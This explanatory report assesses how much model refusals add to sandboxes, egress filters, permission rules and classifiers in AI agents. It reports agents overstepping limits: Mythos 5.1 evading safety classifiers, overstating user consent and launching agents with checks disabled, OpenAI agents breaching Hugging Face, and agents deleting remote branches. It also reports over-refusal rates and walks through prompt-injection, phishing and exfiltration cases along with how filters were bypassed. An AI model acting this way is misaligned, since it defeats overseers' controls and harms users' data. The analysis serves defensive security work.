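# How much security model refusals add to sandboxes, egress filters and permissions

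## What refusals and deterministic controls do

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files or send messages. Developers guard agents in two ways. They train the model to refuse, which means declining requests it judges harmful or stopping partway through a task that turns out to be harmful. They also wrap the model in ordinary software that limits which files, programs and network addresses its commands can reach. Refusals are one kind of learned layer, a safeguard whose decisions come from a trained model. The surrounding software provides deterministic controls, which make the same decision on the same input whatever the model was trying to do.

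Large developers advise their customers to use both refusals and deterministic controls. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* puts refusals in a "model layer" that is probabilistic by nature, and permissions in an application layer, the only one that builders fully control. Anyone who has to sign off on such a system then has to work out how much the refusals add. A refusal adds nothing against a bad action that the software already blocks, but it may be the only safeguard against one that the software permits.

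### Following one file transfer

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a folder of documents, and someone has planted a line in one of them telling the agent to send a customer list to an outside server. This is prompt injection, an attempt to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in content it reads. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) use almost the same example in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, and argue that the application should treat the line as data and reject the transfer unless the user separately authorised it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a convenient system for tracing such a transfer because Anthropic documents the order of the agent's checks in detail.

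The model is the first safeguard. It receives the planted line in the same stream of text as the employee's request, then writes its next step. If training has worked, the model declines the planted instruction, perhaps warning the employee, and moves no files.

If the model instead writes a command to send the file, ordinary code handles it. Permission rules allow a given tool or command, block it, or require asking a person. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, according to Anthropic's permissions documentation. If that match is a deny rule, the upload is blocked, and if it is an allow rule, the command skips the reviewers that come next, with some exceptions.

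When no rule matches and the session is in auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, the command goes to a classifier, a separate model that labels actions as safe or unsafe. Anthropic lists sending sensitive data to external endpoints among the actions the classifier blocks by default. In manual mode, a person is asked to allow or deny the action before it runs. Auto mode also falls back to asking the person after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled test in which 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

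A command that gets this far runs inside the sandbox, if someone has turned it on. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks an agent can reach. The operating system enforces these limits on every program the command starts. According to Anthropic's documentation, commands in the Claude Code sandbox can by default write only inside the working directory but can read most of the computer. So the sandbox blocks access to the customer list only if an administrator has put the folder containing it on the denied list.

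The egress filter comes last and controls outgoing network traffic, usually with a list of permitted destinations. Claude Code's filter is a proxy server outside the sandbox that blocks connections to addresses not on the list. Anthropic uses the example of a malicious file telling an agent to send out customer data to explain why network controls are worth having even though it trains its models to resist such instructions.

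In auto mode, sandboxed commands start with no network access. The agent lists the hosts that a command needs, the classifier reviews them along with the command, and approval opens those hosts for that command only. Code then enforces the list exactly, but the classifier is a trained model and can wrongly approve a host, which the filter would then allow.

### How developers train a refusal

The simplest way to train a model to refuse is by imitation. Developers pair harmful requests with written refusals, mix these pairs into a larger set of ordinary requests and helpful answers, and train the model to reproduce the answers. For a request x with target answer y, training minimizes −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the target answer, given the request and the tokens before it. This objective doesn't measure harm; it makes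 refusals likely after the kinds of requests that were paired with refusals in the training data. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier work, a training set with only about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

Other methods train the model on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts the rankings, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation drops the reward model and trains the language model on the ranked pairs. *RISA* (2026) traces the development of these methods and also covers one in which a model criticises and revises its own answers and is then trained on the revised versions.

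*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared several of these approaches on the same three open models, with closely matched safety data. In Gemma-2-9B, the share of adversarial harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer fell from 59.1% before training to 44.2% with plain imitation and 3.4% with a preference method. Refusals of harmless prompts that merely look alarming rose from 0.4% to 36.0% with imitation and 31.6% with the preference method. Adding written safety reasoning to imitation kept these needless refusals to 0.8%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 38.6% of the adversarial prompts. These are small models trained in an academic setting, so the exact rates are weak evidence about a commercial agent, and the overall pattern is more useful. Training changed the rates, but in most cases it did not bring harmful answers to zero, and it usually made the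 model refuse more requests that it should have answered.

Refusals shape what a model tends to do without limiting what it can do. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and safety training lowers the probability of tokens that begin a harmful answer or command, but it leaves the model's tools connected. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes the same distinction between training, system prompts and classifiers, which affect "what the agent tends to do", and sandboxes and egress controls, which limit what it can reach. A deny rule that names a whole tool also limits what the model can do, because Claude Code removes that tool from the model's context and the model can't call it, however inclined it is to do so.

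Refusals have also become harder to count. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's older practice of training a model to comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. This worked well against openly malicious prompts but was brittle when the intent was unclear. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to training that focuses on whether the output is safe. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which might come from someone planning a July 4th show or someone building explosives. A model can answer safely in general terms, but a tally that records only refusals and compliance will misclassify that answer. A file transfer leaves less room for a middle category, because the customer list is either sent or not.

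### Why the same request gets different answers

Language models usually choose each token at random, weighted by probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often they choose less likely tokens. A model with an 80% chance of refusing a request will sometimes comply when the same request is repeated.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models respond differently to the same harmful prompt. He gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, labels changed on 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen attributes this to how graphics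 processors round their arithmetic, and partly to noise in the labelling.

The instability varied widely by topic. In Larsen's rough sorting by keyword, 89.3% of copyright requests were unstable and none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Prompts with an obviously alarming word drew steadier refusals, though the correlation was weak. This fits a finding in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of why models refuse harmless requests, that stock refusal sentences in the training data push models to rely on superficial cues at the expense of meaning. If a refusal depends partly on wording, rewording the request can change the model's decision even when random sampling would not.

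The risk that a model will comply with a harmful request grows with repeated attempts. If it complies 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An egress filter that blocks an address on the first attempt will still block it on the fiftieth, as long as nobody edits the list.

### Refusals, classifiers and LLM judges

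A refusal comes from the model doing the work, which has already read the planted line and may have been swayed by it, whereas a classifier is separate from that model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results because they can carry hostile text. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision on each action, then reasons at more length about the ones it flagged.

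An LLM judge is a general language model asked for a verdict on a proposed action. Anthropic calls its auto mode reviewer a classifier, but it is also an LLM judge, because it is a general Claude model working from a fixed prompt. Experiments also use LLM judges as graders, and the choice of judge can change the results. Larsen found a flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B of 32% with one judge and 27.3% with another.

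Most published measurements of agent safeguards concern classifiers and judges rather than refusals. For example, Anthropic reports that its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped what its user had authorised. The agent had attempted all 52 actions, so the figure measures the classifier's performance only on actions the agent had already chosen to attempt. It does not show how often the agent would have held back unprompted, which is needed to estimate how much security refusals add.

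### What "deterministic" promises

"Deterministic" describes how a control reaches a decision, but the quality of that decision depends on the rule someone wrote. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had an egress filter that allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers because the product couldn't function without it. An outside report showed that a malicious file could induce the agent to upload a user's documents through that permitted address to an attacker's account. The filter let the upload through because the destination was on its list. Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," and has since fixed the problem.

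Permission rules have a similar weakness. A rule about shell commands matches the text of a command, but the same program can be run with different text. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends the sandbox for that purpose. However, Anthropic also notes in its sandbox guide that any setup that allows outgoing traffic can still leak whatever the agent can read. Approval prompts are only partly deterministic, because code can decide when to ask but a person decides whether to approve. Microsoft wants code to decide when to ask. A model that makes that decision itself can be manipulated into not requesting review.

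Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend deterministic controls wherever a security property "can be expressed outside the model", since people can audit them and they do not require a model to reason perfectly under attack. A rule such as "no uploads except to these five addresses" is simple to write as code. But only a person or a trained model, which can interpret meaning, can attempt to apply a rule such as "no uploads that this employee would object to". Refusals may therefore add protection that deterministic controls cannot, though perhaps not much. In Anthropic's view, the model layer could not have helped in the Cowork case, because nothing in the transfer looked anomalous.

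### Why developers stack layers

The usual argument for having several imperfect layers is that their miss rates multiply. Suppose the refusal misses 10% of harmful actions, and so does the classifier. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, 100 get past the refusal. If the classifier misses 10% of those, 10 get past both, for a joint miss rate of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

The calculation is right only if the failures are independent, meaning that the classifier catches the same share of the 100 actions the model failed to refuse as it does of harmful actions in general. Those 100 could be the well-disguised ones. If the same disguise works on the classifier, all 100 get through and the joint miss rate stays at 10%, whereas none gets through if the two layers miss entirely different actions. If each layer misses 10%, the joint miss rate can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and only measuring the overlap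 can narrow that range.

Anthropic's auto mode has a probe that scans incoming content for injected instructions and a classifier that reviews outgoing actions. Anthropic writes that the "two layers compound" and that getting past both is "significantly harder than either alone". The design gives some reason to believe this, because the classifier never receives the planted text that may have fooled the probe and the agent. This is still an inference from the design, and the layers could share unintended weaknesses because both are trained models from one developer.

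So the miss rates alone are not enough for the multiplication. Someone assessing a real agent has to find out how much harm refusals prevent that the sandbox, egress filter and permission rules would have let through, and whether refusals tend to fail on the same occasions as the other layers. They also have to decide how much credit to give a barrier that can stop one attempt and fail on the next, since an attacker may be free to keep trying. The people running the agent affect its security too, because if they see it refuse often enough, they may come to rely on its refusals and loosen the other controls.

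## Deciding which threats a refusal can stop

A refusal can stop an attack only if the attack passes through the model and something in the model's input looks harmful. The first step is therefore to list the threats an agent faces and check both conditions for each. Some designers skip this step. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems for agents, found six systems with no threat model, meaning no statement of who might attack and how. Another three aim only to prevent leaks of sensitive data.

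Anthropic sorts the risks to its agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. User misuse includes malice and carelessness, such as running a destructive command without understanding it. In model misbehaviour, the agent takes a harmful action nobody asked for. External attackers may plant instructions in content the agent reads, or attack the software around the model by conventional means. These categories describe where the harm comes from, but a refusal depends on what reaches the model. The categories can also overlap, as when a phishing victim pastes in an attacker's instruction, so it helps to work through five narrower cases.

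### A user who openly asks for harm

Refusals are most likely to work here, because the request itself describes the harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a test of refusals in Claude Code. Anthropic gave its models the standard Claude Code tools and 61 prompts that broke its usage policy, such as requests for malware, and ran each prompt 10 times. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time and Opus 5, another recent model, 83.6%. The test left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic may add in production, so it comes close to measuring refusals alone. A model's refusal rate for one kind of misuse is a poor guide to its rate for another, since the order reversed on a separate set of 112 malicious tasks that involved operating a computer. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of those tasks and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%.

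Deterministic controls can be useless against this kind of user. Saving malware as a text file in the working directory breaks no file or network rule, and the user can then copy the file elsewhere and run it. In that case, only a refusal, or a classifier or LLM judge that reads the request, can prevent the harm. If the user instead asks the agent to attack an outside server directly, an egress filter can block the connection.

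Users can also make a harmful request look legitimate. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify.

### A user deceived into pasting a harmful instruction

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic phished an employee in a controlled internal exercise. The email looked like ordinary collaboration and asked the employee to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but one of the setup steps was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The employee launched Claude Code with the prompt. Across 25 retries, Claude completed the theft 24 times.

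The model was involved in every run, so the attack met the first condition for a refusal, but it failed the second because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic's model-layer defences check an action against what the user wants. Anthropic's view was that this left "nothing anomalous for a classifier to catch", and that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

That may be a little generous to the model. Sending credentials to an unfamiliar server is odd whoever asks for it, and a careful contractor might have questioned it. But Anthropic found a drawback to judging actions without regard to the user's wishes when it designed the classifier for auto mode. A version that read only the agent's tool calls, and none of the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

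Refusals prevented at most one theft in 25 runs of this phishing prompt, and Anthropic doesn't explain why the theft failed in that run. Twenty-five runs of one prompt can't give a success rate for phishing in general, and a clumsier prompt might have succeeded less often.

According to Anthropic, only the environment is an effective defence here. Egress controls would block the transfer regardless of intent, and filesystem boundaries would prevent the agent from accessing the credentials. In the Claude Code sandbox, an administrator would first have to add the credentials folder to the denied list.

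After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. Anthropic then added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text, to the thread to detect whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

### Instructions planted in content the agent reads

An agent that finds such a prompt in a Slack thread can compare it with the task its user set. An order to send out credentials doesn't fit a request to summarise the thread, so a well-trained model has a real chance of declining it. If the model obeys anyway, a classifier can make the same comparison. Anthropic points out that its classifier doesn't need to read the planted text, because sending secrets to an outside address goes against the user's request, regardless of what prompted the action.

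The comparison helps less when the planted instruction looks like part of the task. Mozilla's 0DIN team demonstrated this on Claude Code in June 2026, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*. The team's code repository had no obvious malicious content, but its routine setup steps could lead the agent to run code that gave an attacker access to the developer's machine. A developer who asks an agent to set up a project wants it to follow the setup steps.

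Training a model to ignore every instruction it finds would not be a good fix. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from organizations including Google, NVIDIA and several universities, notes that agents often have to follow instructions they discover, for example when learning to use an unfamiliar service from its documentation. Refusals provide some protection against planted instructions, but an attacker who knows what the agent is working on can weaken it.

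### A harmful step nobody asked for

When an agent misbehaves unprompted, there is no harmful request to decline, so the model has to recognise the harm in its own next step. Besides prompt injection, Anthropic lists three reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager and goes beyond what the user would approve, it misjudges how much damage an action could do, or it pursues a goal of its own. An overeager agent is trying to help, and a mistaken one may have taken a shared database for a test copy. In either case, the model is unlikely to refuse, because it would have to reject the step using the same judgement that produced it.

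Training can still make such steps rarer. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model launched other agents with permission checks disabled. It did these things to finish the user's task, and they occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At just under that rate, a million completions would include almost 100 detected cases, plus any that monitoring missed.

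In a far more serious case, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal training and evaluation. They also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a containment failure, with no outside attacker directing the agents. The incident is poor evidence about what refusals would have done, because OpenAI had disabled some model-level safeguards for these runs. It is better evidence about sandboxes, since the agents' direct connections were restricted but they still reached the internet through a shared service meant to supply software packages.

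The paper proposes treating the model as untrusted and blocking prohibited actions regardless of their cause. A control that does this properly works equally well against an overeager agent and a hijacked one, but it is difficult to cover every indirect route to a prohibited action.

### An attack that never reaches the model

Some attacks bypass the model, so even a model that refused every harmful request would not stop them. Anthropic's list of external threats includes conventional attacks on an agent's runtime (the program that carries out its actions) or on its proxy. The company has also fixed flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust it.

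*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) describes other failures in this part of the system. A runtime might approve an action on one target and carry it out on another, or its log might record work that never happened. Metere reports that OpenClaw, a widely used agent runtime, detected none of these failures in a test of 1,600 messages, while Metere's modified version detected all of them. The list of failures is more useful than the scores because the comparison favours the author's product.

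Some attacks involve no agent, so an agent's refusals, permission rules and sandbox are irrelevant to them. *Malware Attacks Target Developers* describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered. Attackers published Claude conversations that looked like installation help and used advertisements to lead developers to them. The deception resembles the one in the February exercise, but here the developers ran the malicious commands themselves.

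### Which layers can act on which threats

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) divides an agent into layers on the principle that controls that work at one layer are "structurally inapplicable" at another. By that principle, a strong layer can't make up for a missing one if the threat never reaches the strong layer. The table applies this reasoning to the five cases. "Yes" means the layer can act on the threat, though it may still fail to stop it.

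| Threat | Refusal | Classifier or LLM judge | Permission rule | Sandbox | Egress filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User openly asks for harm | Yes | Yes | If the harm needs a denied tool or command | If the harm needs files or systems outside it | If the harm needs an unlisted address |
| Deceived user pastes a harmful instruction | Slim | Slim, if it relies on the user's intent | If a rule covers the action | Yes, if it puts the target files out of reach | Yes, unless the address is on the list |
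| Instructions planted in content | Yes, but less if they resemble the task | Yes | If a rule covers the action | Yes, if it puts the target files out of reach | Yes, unless the address is on the list |
| Harmful step nobody asked for | Only if the model recognises the harm | Yes | If a rule covers the action | Yes, for harm outside it | Yes, for harm that needs an unlisted address |
| Attack on the surrounding software | No | No | No, if the attack bypasses the agent's tools | Only for code running inside it | Only for traffic that passes through it |

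Without a table like this, the most common mistake is to apply the refusal rate from the first row to every row. Suppose an assessor expects 100 attacks, made up of 20 open requests for harm, 50 deceived users and 30 attacks on the surrounding software. If the model refuses 90% of open requests, refusals stop 18 of the first 20 attacks. If the deceived users fare as they did in Anthropic's exercise, refusals stop 2 of those 50, and they stop none of the remaining 30. Refusals therefore stop 20 attacks in total, but an assessor who applied the 90% rate to all 100 would expect them to stop 90. The mix is invented, and one phishing prompt is weak evidence for a rate, but a different mix would change the size of the error without removing it.

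### When the agent needs the access it misuses

Most of the entries for deterministic controls depend on someone having written a rule that covers the action. Sometimes no workable rule exists, because the agent needs the same access to do its job. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code repository). The agent started deleting branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which could have been someone else's. Because deleting branches and cancelling jobs are ordinary work, a rule against them would make the agent less useful, but permitting them leaves room for these mistakes.

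Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, tested how much additional rules could improve the detection of dangerous commands. Some dangerous commands contain a recognisable pattern, such as an instruction to wipe a disk. Others look the same as harmless ones. For example, a thief might read a stored password with the same command an engineer uses when fixing a fault. Yang wrote an additional set of rules for cloud systems and tested them on actions that weren't used to write the rules. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but in the categories that depended on intent it stayed at 29% for databases and 50% for software supply chains. Four LLM judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2% on the same test.

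Yang concludes that rules, by construction, cannot separate such look-alikes. This is convincing for rules that match the text of a command, but not for deterministic controls in general. Some of Yang's pairs differ in where the data goes, and an egress filter can separate those by address unless the attacker uses an approved one. The remaining hard cases differ only in content or scope, such as whose job the agent cancels. Similarly, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that words like "sensitive" and "harmful" depend too much on context for formal policy languages to express.

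A trained model can attempt these judgements, but it isn't reliable. Anthropic reviewed the dangerous actions its classifier had let through and found that in most cases the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. The user had said something that sounded like approval, and the classifier didn't check whether it covered the action. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of the real cases of overstepping.

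A refusal would have to come from the same agent that misread the user, so it probably offers less protection than a separate reviewer. Where the task permits, an administrator can avoid relying on either by narrowing the agent's access. Anthropic's example is an agent that can only read a database, which a company can deploy far more broadly than one that can write to live systems. Narrower access doesn't help the user who wants old branches deleted, because the agent needs permission to delete them.

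## Measuring how often refusals fail

After identifying which threats a refusal can act on, an assessor needs to find its miss rate, the share of harmful cases the model lets through. Published miss rates for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, range from about 0.05% to 20%. These rates could all be correct, because the testers used different attacks, gave the model different tools and allowed different numbers of attempts.

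### What an assessor has to fix first

A failure rate means little unless readers also know the model version, the harness (the program that gives the model its tools and instructions), the kind of request, the number of attempts, and whether the attacker could adapt.

How often refusals fail can vary widely between versions of a model. Anthropic ran its models without extra safeguards in 129 browser environments that contained prompt injections by professional attackers. The attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against its successor, Opus 5. Newer models don't always do better. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A good score on one test also may not carry over to another. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, at its release, had the best result yet on a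 prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them. In the browser test, attacks on the same model succeeded 29.7% of the time.

The harness and settings can change the failure rate as much as the model version does. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Letting the model reason at length before acting has no consistent effect. In Anthropic's tests, it cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% of attempts in coding but raised them from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

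Refusals of openly harmful requests are just as sensitive to the setting. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to test websites for security flaws. When the target was a bare dummy page under a real site's address, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task and Opus 4.5 refused 85%. When the flawed pages sat inside a realistic copy of the live site, neither model refused once in 100 runs. GPT-5.2's refusal rate fell from 100% to 62%. The task wording also seems to have differed, so the setting may not explain the whole drop. The result is still awkward, because the models refused more often when the target was a harmless dummy than when it looked real.

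Revising a test can also change a model's score. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 refused 89.0% of malicious requests in Claude Code. It later reported 83.6% from a test with the same description. Anthropic has said that updates to the evaluation shift older models' scores between publications, which probably explains the difference. The test has only 61 prompts, so a rate near 90% could be off by 7 or 8 points in either direction if the model responds to each prompt the same way on all ten runs. The July scores for four Claude models all fell between 89% and 92.4%, so their order is weak evidence about which one refuses best.

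### One attempt and a hundred

Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark measures how easily planted instructions redirect an agent. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time after a single attempt and around 5–6% after 100 attempts in which the attacker kept revising the attack.

If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The reported figure is lower, but rounding alone could account for the gap, since a true rate of 0.055% also rounds to 0.1% and gives 5.4% over 100 independent attempts. The lower figure therefore may not mean that the model resists repeated attempts better than the calculation predicts.

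If the gap is real, the most likely cause is that some scenarios are much weaker than others. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of fooling the model in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has a 63% chance of having succeeded in the weak scenario and still no chance in the others, for an average of 6.3%. For a given single-attempt average, this unevenness lowers the success rate over repeated attempts, while an attacker who learns from failures raises it. Anthropic's two numbers can't separate these effects, so they don't show that the attacker learned nothing or that Opus 4.7 becomes harder to fool with repeated attempts.

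The evidence of unevenness is clearer for an older model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's failure rates on a Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent and each had a 4.7% chance of success, the failure rate for 100 would be 99.2%, and rounding can't explain a difference that large.

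Anthropic has retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because Claude models did so well on it that it no longer distinguished between them. Its replacement is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the testers selected because they worked on many models. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards but ran other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards that improved those models' results.

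| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Success within that many | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The last three rows come from the newer benchmark and shouldn't be compared with the first two. In every row, the independence formula overstates the risk from repeated attempts. It would be unwise to rely on the formula to overstate the risk elsewhere, because the newer benchmark uses a fixed collection of attacks that can't improve in response to Opus 5's answers.

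OpenAI's own tests ranked the three versions of GPT-5.6 differently from the Gray Swan benchmark. On Gray Swan, Sol was the most robust, while attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 30.4% of the time against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. In OpenAI's tests of planted instructions, Sol had the highest failure rate, at 3.77%, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. These are rates per attempt in test environments, not estimates of how likely a breach is in ordinary use.

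Opus 5 resisted prompt injection better than Opus 4.8 on these tests. Commenting on the figures, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) described prompt injection as impossible to prevent in general but increasingly possible to block in specific cases. The benchmark supports the claim about specific cases, but no set of test cases could prove that prevention is impossible in general.

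### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks becomes easier to pass as developers learn what is in it. Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences with attacks designed for each one, even though those defences did well against known attacks. Anthropic cites one such study, by Nasr and colleagues (2025), when it warns that fixed datasets can give "a false sense of security". So a low miss rate on a fixed set is best read as a lower limit on a determined attacker's success rate.

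Anthropic simulates such an attacker more closely with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that searches for weaknesses and improves with practice. In the coding version of the test, Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded. They were spread over 13 scenarios, so the failure rate was 0.56% of attempts, or 32.5% of scenarios if one success counts as a failure for the whole scenario.

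The right figure depends on how many tries an attacker gets before someone notices. Anthropic argues that its test deliberately gives the attacker an advantage, because real attackers don't know the details of the system they target and risk detection with every attempt. This argument is fair for a company's private deployment but weaker for a product on general sale, because an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on it, though without the victim's files and settings.

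An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better than Shade did in the coding test, because Shade trained on earlier models and then applied what it had learned to Opus 5. Anthropic has previously rewarded outside participants for attacking its newest model directly, but it was still setting up that exercise for Opus 5 when it published these results.

### The Trajectory Labs test

Most of these tests cover the model without the rest of the product. In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran models inside Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with and without the separate reviewer that checks proposed actions. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results. Trajectory Labs tried each of 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times, and did not share the scenarios with Anthropic. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm,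 such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Model and product | Reviewer off | Reviewer on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 attempts for each model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The column with the reviewer off is more useful for judging refusals, because almost nothing except the model's own behaviour could then prevent the planted instruction from causing harm. If the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The reviewer had almost nothing left to block, so the test is little help in measuring how much Claude Code's classifier adds. In Codex, the reviewer cut successful attacks from about 137 to 42, a reduction of roughly 70%.

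The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results, so none of the four models faced attacks tuned to it. It isn't clear which company this favours. Attacks that work on one Claude model may carry over more easily to its relatives, which would make the test harder for Anthropic. But Anthropic may also have trained its newer models to resist the weaknesses that the attacks exploited in Opus 4.7. The test doesn't measure what an attacker could do after practising on Opus 5 or Sol.

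Some smaller differences also affect the comparison. Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at a high one. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser tools, which lacked the protections in each company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the results.

### What zero failures can prove

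Zero successes in 720 attempts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 720 independent attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. Any higher rate would probably have produced at least one success.

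But the attempts may not be independent, because each scenario was tried ten times. A model that detects a trick once will probably detect it on the other nine tries. Larsen's experiment with repeated prompts supports this, since his open models gave most harmful prompts the same kind of response every time. In the extreme case, where all ten tries at a scenario always have the same result, the test contains only 72 independent results and the bound rises to about 4%. The proper figure is between 0.4% and 4%, and finding it would require data on how often the same attack succeeds on one try and fails on the next.

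Pooling the three Claude models' 2,160 attempts would not tighten the bound for any one model. The models faced the same 72 scenarios, and models from one developer may well share weaknesses.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's browser test, in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with the extra safeguards on. The test had 129 scenarios with ten attempts each, so the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.2% if every attempt is counted separately and 2.3% if each scenario is counted once.

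Even at the lower bound for the Trajectory Labs test, 0.4% per attempt, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once. All these bounds assume that future attacks resemble the ones in the test, so they don't apply to an attacker who has found a new method. The zeros were measured with the model, the input scanner and the classifier working together, so an assessor can't attribute them to refusals.

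### Harm in realistic workspaces

The tests so far all involve someone trying to cause harm. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also measured what coding agents do when nobody is attacking them. It tested 13 models on 716 tasks each, for a total of 9,308 runs, in sandboxed workspaces with source code, configuration files and version history. In 289 of the tasks, the workspace contained malicious instructions. Another 186 offered a risky shortcut to an ordinary goal. In the remaining 241, something in the workspace, such as a comment or a configuration file, showed that a reasonable-sounding request would be unsafe to carry out.

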